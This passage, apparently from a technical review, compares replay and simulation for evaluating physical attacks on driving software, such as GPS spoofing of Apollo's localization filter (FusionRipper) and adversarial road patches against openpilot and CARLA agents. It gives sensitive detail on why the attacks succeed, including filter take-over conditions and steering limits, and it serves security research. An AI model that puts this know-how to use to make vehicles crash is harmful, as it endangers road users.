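Shen and colleagues tested FusionRipper in a simulator by connecting LGSVL to Apollo 5.0 with all its modules running, including perception, prediction and planning. They simulated one attack that pushed the car to the left and one that pushed it to the right. Both times the car left its path and crashed, once into a road barrier and once into a stop sign. The perception module, which the replay had left out, did not prevent either collision.

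However, Shen and colleagues published these runs as demonstration videos and gave no success rate. They also chose the surroundings, which partly determined whether a deviation ended in a collision. The two runs show that the attack can get through the complete software, but not how often it would. The success rate from the replay cannot be used instead, because the replay ran Apollo 2.5, the latest version that could use Baidu's recording directly, and because the only noise in the simulated laser data was artificial noise that the team had added.

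### The road patch on two virtual roads

The simulator test of the road patch was more systematic. The team built two scenes, a highway with a concrete barrier to the left of the lane and a local road with an oncoming truck, and placed a patch on each road. An attack counted as a success if the car hit the barrier or the truck.

The car started 50 or 100 metres before the patch, at nine sideways positions between the left and right edges of the lane. This makes 18 starting positions on each road, and the team ran each of them ten times. The attack succeeded from all of them:

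| | Highway | Local road |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 65 mph | 45 mph |
| Lane width | 3.6 m | 2.7 m |
| Average largest deviation | 0.76 m | 0.55 m |
| Average time to success | 0.97 s | 1.36 s |

The team's table lists 100 successes in 100 runs for each road, although ten runs at each of 18 positions would make 180.

Without the patch, the car's largest deviation averaged at most 0.018 metres, so the simulation itself caused almost no drift. This is an advantage over Sato and Chen's replays, in which the car sometimes strayed far from the recorded path without any attack.

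The approaches from the 18 starting positions had become more alike by the time the patch took effect, because openpilot first steered the car towards the middle of the lane in every run. The simulation also covered only two roads, whereas the replay used 40 recorded clips. The simulated patch was 70 metres long, nearly twice the 36 metres of the standard patch in the replay. The software was openpilot 0.6.6, against which the attack had succeeded in 90% of replayed scenarios, compared with 100% for version 0.7.0. The perfect score in the simulator therefore doesn't show that the replay underestimated the attack. The simulation also left out functions that usually accompany lane centering, such as automatic emergency braking, so the team also ran a test with a real car.

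Liang, Jiao and colleagues (2021), in *WIP* ("work in progress"), used the same combination of openpilot and LGSVL to trace the patch's effect from module to module. As the car approached the patch, openpilot's confidence in the detected lane lines dropped sharply, before the car began to drift. openpilot plans its path as a weighted average of the lane lines and a separately predicted driving path, and the weights depend on this confidence. The planner therefore relied mostly on the predicted path, which the patch had already bent to the left.

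In these runs the car moved more than a metre sideways, enough to enter the opposite lane, and then returned to its own lane after passing the patch. Whether such a drift ends in a crash depends on what is beside the lane, which researchers choose when they use a simulator.

### Complete driving programs in CARLA

Wong and colleagues studied driving programs from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition that gives all entries the same interface for sensor data and driving commands. A researcher can therefore test several programs in the same car and on the same route without adapting any of them. From nine open-source entries, the team chose three that rely on camera images and not lidar: TCP, NEAT and Rails.

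The tests used a straight road and a right turn in one of CARLA's virtual towns. Without an attack, all three programs drove both routes without an infraction. The team then placed patches in the scene and scored the drives with the competition's measures, such as lane infractions and the share of the route completed. They assumed the attacker knew the program's vision model but not the rest of its code.

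The stopping attack worked against all three programs on the straight road. Wong and colleagues repeated it three times against TCP with the same result, while a patch of random noise had no effect. A patch designed without allowing for colour and lighting in CARLA also failed. Because the simulated daylight bleached the colours, they eventually gave the patch a surface unaffected by the scene's lighting. A printed patch on a real road cannot have such a surface, so the result is better evidence about the programs than about what would happen outdoors.

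Steering attacks at first failed completely against TCP and NEAT. The patches changed the direction the vision model predicted, but the cars kept to their lanes. To find out why, the team switched off individual safeguards. Once TCP's rule for following GPS waypoints was off, the patch pushed the car out of its lane. The attack still failed against NEAT with its rule off, probably because of the controller that converts the model's output into steering.

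The team then removed the patches and replaced the model's output with a constant left turn, which is the most any attack on the model could achieve. With the rules switched on, neither car left its lane. Wong and colleagues calculate that TCP's rule alone makes steering attacks impossible in at least 30% of the locations in the town.

The study reports no steering attack on Rails. Rails sends the model's commands directly to the car and does not use GPS waypoints, so it has no comparable rule to override the model. It might well be the easiest of the three to steer off course, but the study doesn't show this.

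The GPS rule protects the car only if the satellite position is correct, and the study assumed the attacker could not falsify it. A simulator could also test an attack that combines a patch with a false satellite signal.

### Scenes, engineering and computing time

Ready-made scenes save researchers some of the work of building a virtual road. PASS offers 45 stop-sign scenarios and almost 1,000 traffic-light scenarios, which vary in road type, speed limit, weather and lighting. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that these scenarios can't cover every unexpected event in real traffic.

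The driving software can take more work to set up than the scene. According to Wong and colleagues, researchers who want to attack Apollo or Autoware have to set up their own version of the system and their own scenarios, which makes their results hard to compare. Using the CARLA Leaderboard avoids most of this work.

Detailed simulation is also slow. Sorokin and colleagues needed about 30 seconds per test for emergency braking in CARLA and more than five minutes for a highway scenario in BeamNG.tech, another detailed simulator. In *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025), scenarios in CARLA took about 13 minutes on average. Testing 18 starting positions on two roads, with ten repeats each, would require 360 runs, which would take three hours at 30 seconds per run and more than three days at 13 minutes. This is practical for a final test, but not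 for designing a patch over thousands of rounds.

Simple simulators are faster, by a factor of 1.8 to 4 in the experiments of Sorokin and colleagues, because they don't generate sensor data. The driving software receives the true positions of the surrounding objects, and a few equations describe the car's motion. Since there is no camera image, a patch cannot affect the software. Researchers can use such simulators to study attacks only if they insert the consequences by hand, for example by deleting an object from the list that the planner receives.

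### Different results from identical tests

A simulator can give different results when it runs the same test twice. Software testers call such a test "flaky". *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) names physics calculations, image rendering and concurrency (several computations running at once, in an order that can vary) as possible causes.

*On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) reports significant variation between CARLA runs with the same starting conditions and sequence of events. Later that year, CARLA (2021) announced fully deterministic physics for its synchronous mode, in which the simulator waits for the driving software before each step. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* still lists non-determinism among CARLA's problems, and notes that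 CARLA doesn't record how many of the requested vehicles and pedestrians it actually placed in the scene.

Estimates of how many simulated driving tests are flaky differ widely. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study by Osikowicz and colleagues, who found that a third of the driving scenarios they ran in CARLA were potentially flaky. In *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022), the share was only 1% to 5%, depending on what counted as a failed test. Scenarios that the car narrowly passes or fails are presumably the most likely to change outcome when rerun.

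One crash in one run is therefore weak evidence that an attack works. The car might have crashed without the attack, or might not crash the next time. Researchers can address this by repeating each scenario many times with and without the attack, as in the road patch study. FusionRipper's two demonstrations and the three repeats of the stopping attack on TCP provide weaker evidence.

Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish this problem from the reality gap. Repeating a test reduces random variation but does not bring the result closer to reality, because a simulator could give the same wrong result every time.

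Switching simulators can also change the result. Sorokin and colleagues ran 592 scenarios without attacks in both a simple and a detailed simulator. The two simulators gave the same pass or fail result in 78.5% of the scenarios for one driving system, Autoware Mini, and in 62.3% for another, FrenetiX.

This agreement came almost entirely from scenarios that the car passed in both simulators. Only 6.5% to 25.4% of the failures in one simulator also occurred in the other, depending on the driving system and on which simulator is the starting point. This low agreement on failures matters more for evaluating attacks than the overall rate, because an attack succeeds by making the car fail. Sorokin and colleagues write that the simple simulators mainly missed failures that the detailed ones found, but their precision and recall figures imply that the simple simulators more often reported failures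 that the detailed ones did not confirm. It is therefore unclear which error was more common.

Two detailed simulators might agree more often. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes running tests in several simulators and trusting the results more when the simulators agree. This should help filter out the quirks of a single simulator, but it multiplies computing time and cannot reveal an error that all the simulators share.

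### Which simulators remain in use

FusionRipper's simulator test, the road patch test and PASS all depend on LGSVL, which LG stopped maintaining. It suspended development on 1 January 2022 and announced that there would be no further fixes. The last version needs an online service to download maps and vehicles and to start simulations, and LG promised to make a reasonable effort to keep this service running only until the end of June 2022. The simulator's source code stayed online, but LG had no plans to release the code of the service. *SORA SVL*, a volunteer project, began work on a local replacement for it. Repeating the 2020 tests requires a workaround of this kind or rebuilding the scenes in another simulator.

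CARLA is the obvious alternative. Its developers moved it to a newer game engine in *CARLA 0.10.0 Release with Unreal Engine 5.5!* (2024), but have also continued the older series. *CARLA 0.9.16 Release* (September 2025) added connections to NVIDIA's rendering tools and was still the newest release on CARLA's website in April 2026. BeamNG.tech was also in use in 2026, in the study by Sorokin and colleagues.

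Older results can be hard to repeat even when the simulator is still maintained. Wong and colleagues report using CARLA 0.9.10, but the function for changing an object's surface during a run was only added in 0.9.13. Anyone repeating their study would first have to find out how they combined that function with the older version.

### Replay and simulation, part by part

Lambertenghi and colleagues divide a test into six parts: the scenario (road, weather and light), the actors (other road users), perception (what the sensors observe), localization, actuation (steering, brakes and the car's motion) and the computing platform, which includes the driving software. Their scheme counts recorded content as real, but the table below separates the two because a recorded driver, unlike a real one, cannot react to the attacked car. "Modelled" means that software calculated the part, and "absent" means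 that the test did not include it.

None of the tests used the car's own computer, so delays that occur only on that hardware could not affect the results. Shen and colleagues replayed their recording on a server, and openpilot, which normally runs on a dedicated device in the car, received simulated images through the team's bridge.

| Part of the test | Replay of FusionRipper | Replay of the road patch | Simulation of both attacks |
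|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Recorded | Recorded | Modelled |
| Actors | Absent | Recorded | Modelled |
| Perception | Absent | Recorded, then altered by a model | Modelled |
| Localization | Recorded, then altered by a model | Absent | Modelled inputs for FusionRipper, absent for the road patch |
| Actuation | Modelled | Modelled | Modelled |
| Computing platform | Real software (part of Apollo), car's computer absent | Real software (openpilot), car's computer absent | Real software, car's computer absent |

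## How each method handles sensor noise

Laser distance measurements are off by a centimetre or two, satellite positions shift when signals bounce off buildings, and inertial sensor errors build up over time. According to Shen and colleagues, the FusionRipper attack depends on such errors. How well a replay or simulator predicts the attack's success therefore depends on how closely its noise resembles the noise on a real road.

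### How a Kalman filter weighs a new reading

Apollo's fusion algorithm is a Kalman filter, the usual choice for this task. It stores an estimate of the car's position, speed and orientation, together with the uncertainty of that estimate, P. Between position readings, the filter moves the estimate forward using the inertial sensors, and P normally grows. Each position that arrives from the satellite receiver or the laser matching has its own uncertainty, R. In one dimension, the filter corrects its estimate as follows:

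$$K = \frac{P}{P + R}, \qquad \hat{x} = x + K(z - x), \qquad \hat{P} = (1 - K)P$$

Here $x$ is the predicted position, $z$ is the measured position, and $K$ is the weight the filter gives to the difference between them. $P$ and $R$ are variances, so their square roots are typical errors in metres.

Suppose a satellite reading has R = 0.01, a typical error of 10 centimetres. If P = 0.0025 (5 centimetres), the weight is 0.0025 / 0.0125 = 0.2. If P = 0.04 (20 centimetres), it is 0.04 / 0.05 = 0.8. A false reading 20 centimetres to the right of the estimate moves the estimate 4 centimetres in the first case and 16 in the second.

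Sensor noise makes a false reading more likely to have a large effect. Poor readings come with a high measurement noise covariance (R), so they barely reduce the filter's uncertainty (P). If the next reading is false, it arrives while the filter is still uncertain and shifts the estimate a lot.

A Kalman filter usually also has an outlier test, which discards or gives less weight to a reading too far from the estimate. Apollo uses a common version that compares $(z - x)^2 / (P + R)$ with a fixed threshold, usually 3.841. In the example, the test allows a difference of up to 22 centimetres when P = 0.0025 and up to 44 centimetres when P = 0.04. Greater uncertainty both loosens the test and increases the weight given to the reading, so the largest false reading that passes moves the estimate by about 4 centimetres in the first case and 35 centimetres in the second.

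Laser matching provides the main correction. Apollo receives five laser-based positions for every satellite position, and each pulls the estimate back towards the car's true position. If each had a weight of 0.5, five would reduce an error to 3% of its original size. If uncertain laser matching lowered the weight to 0.1, 59% of the error would remain, and the next false satellite position would add to it. Once the estimate is far enough from the true position, the outlier test starts to reject the laser-based positions. Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect. From then on, only the false satellite positions update the estimate, and the deviation grows exponentially.

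### A recorded trace and a trace without noise

To find out when this happens, Shen and colleagues ran Apollo's fusion algorithm on Baidu's recording and on a synthetic trace without noise. In the synthetic trace, the car drove down a straight road at a constant 45 miles per hour. Its laser-based and satellite positions were exact, with their uncertainty fixed at the recording's median, and its inertial readings were derived from its path.

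In both traces, the team examined ten-second windows of ten satellite readings each. For each reading, a program tried many false positions and kept the one that moved the estimate furthest. The team describes the result as an upper bound on what an attacker could achieve, but choosing the best position one reading at a time may not find the best sequence of ten.

In the synthetic trace, no window produced a deviation above 0.076 metres. In the recorded trace, 90.3% of the windows exceeded that value, 24% reached the 0.895 metres needed to leave a local road, and 14% passed 2 metres. The deviation grew exponentially in every window that passed 2 metres. Removing the laser-based positions from the synthetic trace produced the same kind of growth, which supports the explanation that the filter had in effect stopped using them.

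Shen and colleagues then used the filter's equations to derive four factors that could affect the deviation. They measured how each factor was related to the take-over effect in the recording, using Pearson's correlation and Fisher's exact test. The odds ratio from Fisher's test is the odds of a take-over when the factor is present divided by the odds when it is absent, so a value of 1 means no relationship.

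| Factor | Correlation | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty of the filter's estimate at the start | 0.42 | 21.09 |
| Uncertainty of the laser matching | 0.44 | 11.78 |
| Distance between the laser-based position and the unattacked estimate | 0.12 | 5.91 |
| Inertial readings | 0.01 | 1.95 |

The team concluded that the most likely causes were the filter's uncertainty and the uncertainty of the laser matching. Both have odds ratios above 9, the team's threshold for a strong relationship, but their correlations are slightly below its threshold of 0.5.

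The very small p-values (2 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the correlation with the filter's uncertainty) overstate the evidence because the tests treat the windows as independent. The p-values correspond to about 200 ten-second windows, but a 257-second recording fits only 25 separate ones, so the windows must overlap heavily. One long stretch of poor laser matching could account for many of the take-overs.

Two other results support the link between uncertainty and vulnerability. Among the KAIST research recordings, the attack generally did worst on the local-road trace and the highway trace where the filter was most certain for that road type. Two general-purpose robotics filters were also much less accurate than Apollo's, with errors of up to 1.17 and 1.91 metres on Baidu's recording. Even randomly chosen false positions pushed these filters past the off-road threshold in more than 95% of attempts, compared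 with 3.7% for Apollo's. The filters also differ in other ways, so accuracy may not be the only reason.

### Noise or motion?

The car in the synthetic trace never turned, braked or accelerated, whereas the recorded trace comes from a drive on local roads. Comparing the two therefore can't show how much of the difference is due to noise and how much to the car's motion.

The KAIST replays also suggest that the attack can succeed without noise in the laser matching. Shen and colleagues assumed exact laser-based positions with a constant uncertainty, as in the synthetic trace, yet the attack almost always reached the off-road goal. They consider these conditions the hardest for the attacker, which is probably right. The success could instead come from noise in the satellite and inertial readings, the car's movements, or the attack's duration of up to two minutes instead of ten seconds.

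In *The Ghost Navigator* (2025), Zhang, Cheng and colleagues argue that earlier work overlooked motion. They generated noise-free data for several kinds of driving and ran it through their own filter, designed to imitate Apollo's. As the simulated car accelerated harder, the filter gave more weight to the satellite position. With a constant false offset, the deviation was 16.43% larger than expected at an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, and up to 30.96% larger in fast, sharp turns.

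The prediction step uses the car's acceleration and rotation to update both the estimate and P, so two cars with identical sensors can have different uncertainties if one is turning and the other is driving straight.

The experiment shows that motion can matter without noise, but an increase of 16% or 31% is far from a take-over. Zhang and colleagues report that the attack took over Apollo's filter in 16.7% of attempts while the car was turning and accelerating. That test used a real recording, so noise may have contributed. Together, the studies suggest that noise and motion each increase the filter's uncertainty, but neither study appears to have measured how much each contributes in Apollo.

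### Noise in the simulator test

In the simulator test of FusionRipper, Shen and colleagues added independent, zero-mean random errors to the laser points. The lidar's datasheet gives a distance error of 2 centimetres.

Independent errors largely cancel out when a program matches a whole scan to a map. The average of 10,000 such errors of 2 centimetres is typically only 0.2 millimetres. *Invariant EKF Design for Scan Matching-aided Localization* (2015) calculates the uncertainty of scan matching with a low-cost depth camera on the assumption that errors are independent. The resulting values are on the order of nanometres, which the paper calls "completely overoptimistic". Accuracy was actually limited mainly by errors that were correlated and did not average to zero.

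*A New Approach to 3D ICP Covariance Estimation* (2019) lists several sources of such shared errors in lidar, including temperature, surface material, beam angle and faulty calibration. It cites a case where poor calibration distorted scans by 0.22 degrees. At 50 metres, that is an error of about 19 centimetres, and adding more points does not reduce it.

However, independent noise can be harmful. *CELLO-3D* (2018) found that the spread of scan-matching results grew sharply with sensor noise, even on simulated data, because noise changed which points the program paired. All three papers study ICP (iterative closest point), a standard method of aligning two sets of points. Apollo's matching program may respond differently, and Shen and colleagues don't report how uncertain its results were in the simulator.

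The noise model also generates random errors independently for each scan. On a real road, matching can stay poor for seconds, for example along a stretch with few distinctive features or where the map is out of date. FusionRipper relies on such periods. On Baidu's recording, the full attack achieved the off-road goal from 98.0% of starting points, while a version that did not wait for a period of poor matching succeeded from only 10.1%.

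A simulator could reproduce lasting uncertainty in other ways. A virtual road with few features would make matching difficult for as long as the car drove along it, and researchers could create a map mismatch by changing the virtual world after making the map. Shen and colleagues mention neither method, and they describe no added noise in the satellite or inertial readings, although they name satellite noise as one source of the filter's uncertainty. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) notes that simulators often leave out inertial drift, reflected satellite signals and delays.

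The attack still succeeded in both simulator runs. The added noise may have been enough to make the filter uncertain. Alternatively, realistic noise may have been unnecessary because the car's movements, imperfect matching or a difference in the newer version of Apollo left the filter vulnerable. Running the same scenes without the added noise would have helped to separate these explanations.

The two crashes therefore show that the simulator's noise did not prevent the attack, but they are little evidence of whether that noise was realistic. A more informative test would repeat the ten-second window analysis in the simulator. If about 14% of the windows passed 2 metres, as in the recording, that would be some reason to trust the simulated noise. If almost none did, the simulator would probably give false confidence about attacks of this kind.

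### The limits of recorded noise

A recording has realistic noise because it comes from real sensors, but it provides only one sample of that noise. Baidu had released eight recordings with localization data, but only one had all the necessary sensors in a format Shen and colleagues could use. The high success rates in the replay with control feedback come from this single drive. Starting the attack at different moments exposes it to different parts of the noise, but each replay of the recording produces the same noise.

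Shen and colleagues calculated the filter's average uncertainty for 18 KAIST recordings of local roads. It ranged from 0.0032 to 33.37, a factor of about 10,000, although the assumed uncertainty of the laser matching was the same throughout. They chose the three recordings with the lowest values to make the attack as difficult as possible. This is a cautious way to show that an attack works, but the results don't describe a typical drive.

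Recorded noise also depends on the path the car took, but the replay with control feedback keeps it unchanged when the car leaves that path. On a real road, the noise in every sensor could change, not only in the laser matching. If the attacked car drifts two metres to the left, trees or buildings may block different satellites, and an unpaved shoulder would shake the inertial sensors.

Researchers can't test other conditions simply by increasing the noise. If they add 10 centimetres of random error to the laser-based position but leave its recorded uncertainty unchanged, the filter will give the position too much weight, whereas a real matching program might have reported more uncertainty. The altered position could also contradict the inertial readings, which still reflect a smooth drive. Adding noise to the raw laser scans and running the matching program again would be more consistent,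 but this requires a detailed map, which the KAIST data don't include.

Adding noise to recordings is easier when the software does not have to reconcile data from several sensors. *Synthesizing and Identifying Noise Levels in Autonomous Vehicle Camera Radar Datasets* (2025) adds simulated sensor failures and other degradation to camera and radar recordings from nuScenes. It also trains a small model to recognize how degraded the data are, so far with only 5 of the 1,000 recorded scenes. Recovering what a better sensor would have recorded is much harder than adding noise.

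Altered camera recordings have a related problem. When a researcher draws a patch into a recorded image, the camera never captured the new pixels, so they lack the sensor noise found in the rest of the image unless the researcher adds it.

### When noise weakens an attack

Noise in the car's own sensors can help an attacker, but noise in the false signal usually hinders the attack. In the worked example with P = 0.0025, the outlier test accepts a satellite position up to 22 centimetres from the estimate. A false position 20 centimetres from the estimate passes, but with an additional random error of 5.8 centimetres it exceeds the limit more than a third of the time.

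Shen and colleagues used Baidu's recording to test how noise affects their attack. They assumed a typical position error of 5.8 centimetres, mostly from the attacker's imperfect knowledge of where the two cars are, and also varied the uncertainty of the false satellite readings. With errors of the expected size, the success rate fell by only 0.2 percentage points for the off-road goal and 0.8 for the wrong-way goal. With errors three times as large, it fell to 84.3% for the off-road goal and 74.2% for the wrong-way goal.

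Zhang and colleagues tested their own attack, which targets acceleration and fast driving, with the same errors plus a random delay for the attacker's reaction time. The success rate for the off-road goal fell from 96.8% without errors to 90.3% with errors of the expected size and 78.3% with errors three times as large. For the wrong-way goal, it fell from 92.3% to 84.3% and 76.8%.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the two attacks under the largest errors, and FusionRipper succeeded in only 59.5% of cases for the off-road goal and 45.5% for the wrong-way goal. Shen and colleagues reported much higher rates for errors three times the expected size. The gap shows that a success rate measured with a perfectly controlled false signal can be considerably too high. Neither team necessarily made a mistake, since the studies used different attack settings and Zhang and colleagues included timing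 errors.

Replay and simulation both depend on the evaluator's assumptions about noise. A recording contains noise from the car's sensors but not from the attacker's equipment. Neither team transmitted a false satellite signal to a moving car, so both had to estimate how accurate the signal would be.

### Newer noise models for cameras, lidar and radar

Recent models reproduce more than the independent, fixed-size errors of the 2020 simulator test. For cameras, they follow the physics of light. A pixel counts incoming light particles, and the count varies randomly even under constant light. *DiffPhysCam* (2025) approximates the variance of a pixel's value as

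$$\sigma^2 = G^2\mu + \sigma_{\text{read}}^2$$

where $\mu$ is the expected signal, $G$ scales the noise that depends on the signal, and $\sigma_{\text{read}}$ stands for the noise that does not change over time, which comes mainly from reading out the sensor. Bright pixels therefore have more noise in absolute terms, but dark ones have more in proportion to their signal. The expected signal also includes a contribution that grows with the exposure time, even without light.

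*VisionSIM* (2026) adds read noise to ideal images, amplifies the signal according to the camera's sensitivity setting, and rounds it to the levels the camera can store. A real camera then removes noise, adjusts brightness and compresses the image, and each step changes the noise that reaches the driving software.

Researchers can check such models by comparing the noise itself. *MERIT* (2026), which converts unprocessed images from one camera to look like those of another, measures the variance at each brightness level in image areas with little texture. It adjusts the converted images until their variance follows the target camera's curve. *SNIC* (2025) compares real and synthetic noisy images by their peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure of how much an image differs from a clean version. Its calibrated models narrowed the gap between real and synthetic images by 54% to 64% relative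 to a baseline.

Standard simulators leave much of the lidar noise modeling to the user. According to *Mind the Domain Gap* (2025), CARLA's semantic lidar, a simulated sensor that also labels the object each point belongs to, has no built-in noise, so the study added random errors to the measured distances afterwards. *A workflow for generating synthetic LiDAR datasets in simulation environments* (2025) lists other effects that clean simulations leave out, including missing points, reflections that reach the sensor indirectly, and points whose measured distance blends the distances of two surfaces.

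*ModelNet40-E* (2025) includes some of the structure that the 2020 model lacked. Its errors grow with distance and vary with the angle at which the laser hits the surface, and it adds a systematic bias and occasional outliers. Of these additions, the bias matters most for laser matching because it does not cancel out over many points.

*Learning Agile Perceptive Traversal of Sparse 3D Structures for Humanoids* (2026) shows why it helps to measure the actual sensor instead of using generic values. The researchers found that the main distortion in their walking robot's lidar came from the width of the beam rather than from random distance error. At the edge of an object, one beam hits both the object and the background, and the sensor reports a point between them. Their simulation mixes or deletes points at edges, and sometimes repeats a whole frame to represent delay. The method could apply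 to a car, but the values don't, because the sensor covered distances of only 0.3 to 1.5 metres in this setup.

Movement during a scan is another source of error. In the simulation in *Characterizing Lidar Point-Cloud Adversities Using a Vector Field Visualization* (2025), the sensor captures all points at the same instant. A real scanning lidar captures them over the course of a sweep. If a sweep takes a tenth of a second, a car at 45 miles per hour moves two metres between the first point and the last.

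In *A Lightweight Method for Validating Simulated LiDAR Configurations Based on Point Density*, Degenstein, Spengler and colleagues (2026) compare how many points a real and a simulated lidar return from objects at different distances, and combine the differences into one score. They tested three CARLA configurations and present the score as an early check for gross mismatches. The score can't detect the errors discussed above, because a simulated sensor could return the right number of points in slightly wrong places.

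Radar noise is harder to calculate from first principles, so recent work also learns it from data. *RadarSplat* (2025) identifies different types of noise in recorded radar images and models them when it generates new images from a reconstructed scene. *Controllable Radar Simulation with Waveform Parameter Embedding* (2025) compares its simulated data with real radar data using the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much the statistics of two sets of images differ. The FID was 35.8 when the scene description came from lidar and 47.1 when it came from a camera, where lower values mean greater similarity. The paper also reports that the performance of models trained only on real radar data remained stable on the simulated data.

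Such scores show whether simulated data resemble real data, or whether a detector handles both similarly, but not whether an attack would have the same effect. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that better image quality may not change the car's behaviour, while a small timing error can determine whether a car brakes soon enough to pass a test.

There is hardly any research to draw on for attacks on fused localization. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues mapped, 56 dealt with camera perception, 23 with lidar perception, and seven with estimating the car's own position. None had localization as the main aspect of the reality gap it addressed. For FusionRipper, the property to compare would be the uncertainty that the lidar matching outputs from second to second, since that determines how strongly the filter corrects a false position.

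## How each method models the vehicle's motion

Simulators and replays with feedback both need a motion model, a set of equations that predict the car's next position and heading from its speed and steering. The FusionRipper and road patch replays used very simple models, while simulators also calculate the forces on the tyres.

### Converting steering directly into movement

For the FusionRipper replay, Shen and colleagues needed to know how far each steering command moves the car sideways and how much it changes the heading rate. An appendix to the extended version of their paper gives two formulas:

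$$\Delta y = v\,t\,\sin\!\left(\frac{\theta}{\phi}\right), \qquad \Delta\omega = \frac{\theta}{\phi\,t}$$

Here $v$ is the speed, $t$ is the length of one control cycle and $\theta$ is the steering wheel angle. The steering ratio $\phi$ is the number of degrees the steering wheel turns for each degree the front wheels turn, so $\theta/\phi$ is the angle of the front wheels. The first formula assumes that the whole car moves in the direction the front wheels point.

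Suppose a car drives at 20 metres per second (45 mph), the controller runs every 10 milliseconds and the steering wheel stays at 5 degrees. With a steering ratio of 16, the front wheels are at 0.31 degrees. The car moves 1.1 millimetres sideways per cycle, or 0.11 metres per second.

The second formula gives a heading rate of 0.55 radians (31 degrees) per second, as if the car's body turned through the full wheel angle in every 10-millisecond cycle. The two results contradict each other, because a car that has turned 31 degrees in a second is moving sideways at about 10 metres per second, not 0.11.

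The appendix defines $\theta$ as the steering angle. The two formulas would agree if $\theta$ in the second one were instead the change in steering during a cycle, because the heading would then turn once by 0.31 degrees and stay constant, matching the direction of travel in the first formula. The program that produced the results may not have followed the printed text exactly.

### The kinematic bicycle model

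Sato and colleagues used a kinematic bicycle model for the road patch. It merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into another, and assumes that the tyres roll exactly where they point. In the form used by *Vehicle Dynamics Embedded World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), the equations for position $(x, y)$ and heading $\psi$ are

$$\dot{x} = v\cos\psi, \qquad \dot{y} = v\sin\psi, \qquad \dot{\psi} = \frac{v}{L}\tan\delta$$

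where $\delta$ is the front wheel angle and $L$ is the wheelbase, the distance between the axles. Steering changes the heading gradually, and the heading then determines how fast the car moves sideways. With the steering held still, the sideways shift therefore grows with the square of time, whereas in the direct conversion it grows at a constant rate.

The model needs only the steering ratio and the wheelbase, which are in a car's specifications. Sato and colleagues used those of the 2017 Toyota RAV4 that had recorded their clips. For the example above, with a wheelbase of 2.85 metres, the two methods compare as follows:

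| | Direct conversion, as printed | Kinematic bicycle model |
|---|---|---|
| Heading rate | 0.55 rad/s | 0.04 rad/s |
| Sideways shift after one cycle (10 ms) | 1.1 mm | 0.04 mm |
| Sideways shift after 1 second | 0.11 m | 0.38 m |
| Sideways shift after 2 seconds | 0.22 m | 1.53 m |

The direct conversion moves the car too far at first and not far enough later. The two shifts are equal after $2L/v$, or 0.285 seconds in this example, whatever the steering angle.

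### Which attack results depend on the model

FusionRipper's success rate probably depends little on the sideways shift, because the false satellite position and the laser-based position both move with the car.

The heading rate could matter more, because the fusion algorithm uses it to predict the next position. A sustained error of half a radian per second would make the algorithm predict a sharp turn that does not match the laser-based positions. That should have changed the results considerably, but adding the feedback lowered the success rates by only 1.0 and 3.1 percentage points. Either the program did not add such large heading rates, or the steering corrections were much smaller than 5 degrees.

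The conversion also omits sideways acceleration, which a turning car's inertial sensors would measure (0.77 metres per second squared in the bicycle model's version of the example). *The Ghost Navigator* found that acceleration makes the filter give more weight to the satellite position. Omitting sideways acceleration may therefore make FusionRipper look slightly weaker than it is.

Results with a time limit are more sensitive to the choice of motion model. With the steering wheel held at 5 degrees at 20 metres per second, the car reaches the road patch's thresholds of 0.285 and 0.735 metres after 0.9 and 1.4 seconds in the bicycle model. With the direct conversion, it takes 2.6 and 6.7 seconds, longer than the 2.5 seconds allowed, so the same steering would count as a success in one model and a failure in the other. FusionRipper has no such limit. Its attacks lasted up to two minutes, and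 the successful ones took less than 35 seconds on average, so an error of a second or two in the car's response would hardly affect its success rate.

### Steering limits

openpilot's limit of 0.25 degrees per control step lets the steering wheel turn at up to 25 degrees per second. Carmakers and developers set such limits because of the steering hardware and to keep the car stable.

If the wheel stayed at 1.25 degrees for a whole frame, the most that one fooled frame allows, the bicycle model would move the example car 0.24 millimetres sideways, close to Sato and colleagues' figure of 0.3. The direct conversion would give 1.4 millimetres. The fooled frame also leaves the car pointing slightly off course, but even uncorrected, the car would drift only about a centimetre in the following second.

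If the attack keeps turning the steering wheel at the maximum rate, the front wheel angle grows with time, the heading with the square of time and the sideways shift with the cube of time. In the example car, the shift is 0.08 millimetres after one frame, 8 centimetres after ten frames and 64 centimetres after twenty.

At that rate, the car needs at least 0.76 seconds to reach the edge of a local lane at 45 mph, and 0.82 seconds to reach the edge of a highway lane at 65 mph. The patches in the replay succeeded after about 0.9 seconds on average. The RAV4's dimensions differ slightly from the example's, but the patches apparently made openpilot steer almost as fast as it could.

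Because the shift grows with the cube of time, halving the limit makes the attack take only 26% longer. Keeping the example car in its local lane for 2.5 seconds would require a limit about 35 times lower, which would leave too little steering for ordinary driving.

### Delays in the steering

A real steering system also takes time to respond. Sagmeister, Kounatidis and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving*, model this as a fixed delay followed by a gradual approach to the commanded angle:

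$$T\,\dot{\delta}(t) = \delta_{\text{cmd}}(t - t_d) - \delta(t)$$

Here $t_d$ is the delay and $T$ determines how quickly the wheels then follow the command. Neither the direct conversion nor the bicycle model includes a delay. At 20 metres per second, a car with a delay of 0.1 seconds travels two metres before its wheels begin to turn.

A delay of a tenth of a second postpones both the effect of an attack and the software's correction once the car has passed the patch. It matters little for FusionRipper and would not push the road patch past its 2.5-second limit, but it could matter for an attack that succeeds only narrowly.

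### Tyre forces and friction

A tyre produces sideways force only if it slips a little, which means that it moves in a slightly different direction from the one in which it points. Dynamic models calculate this force. For small steering angles, the simplest version is

$$m(\dot{v}_y + v\,\omega) = F_f + F_r, \qquad I\dot{\omega} = l_f F_f - l_r F_r$$

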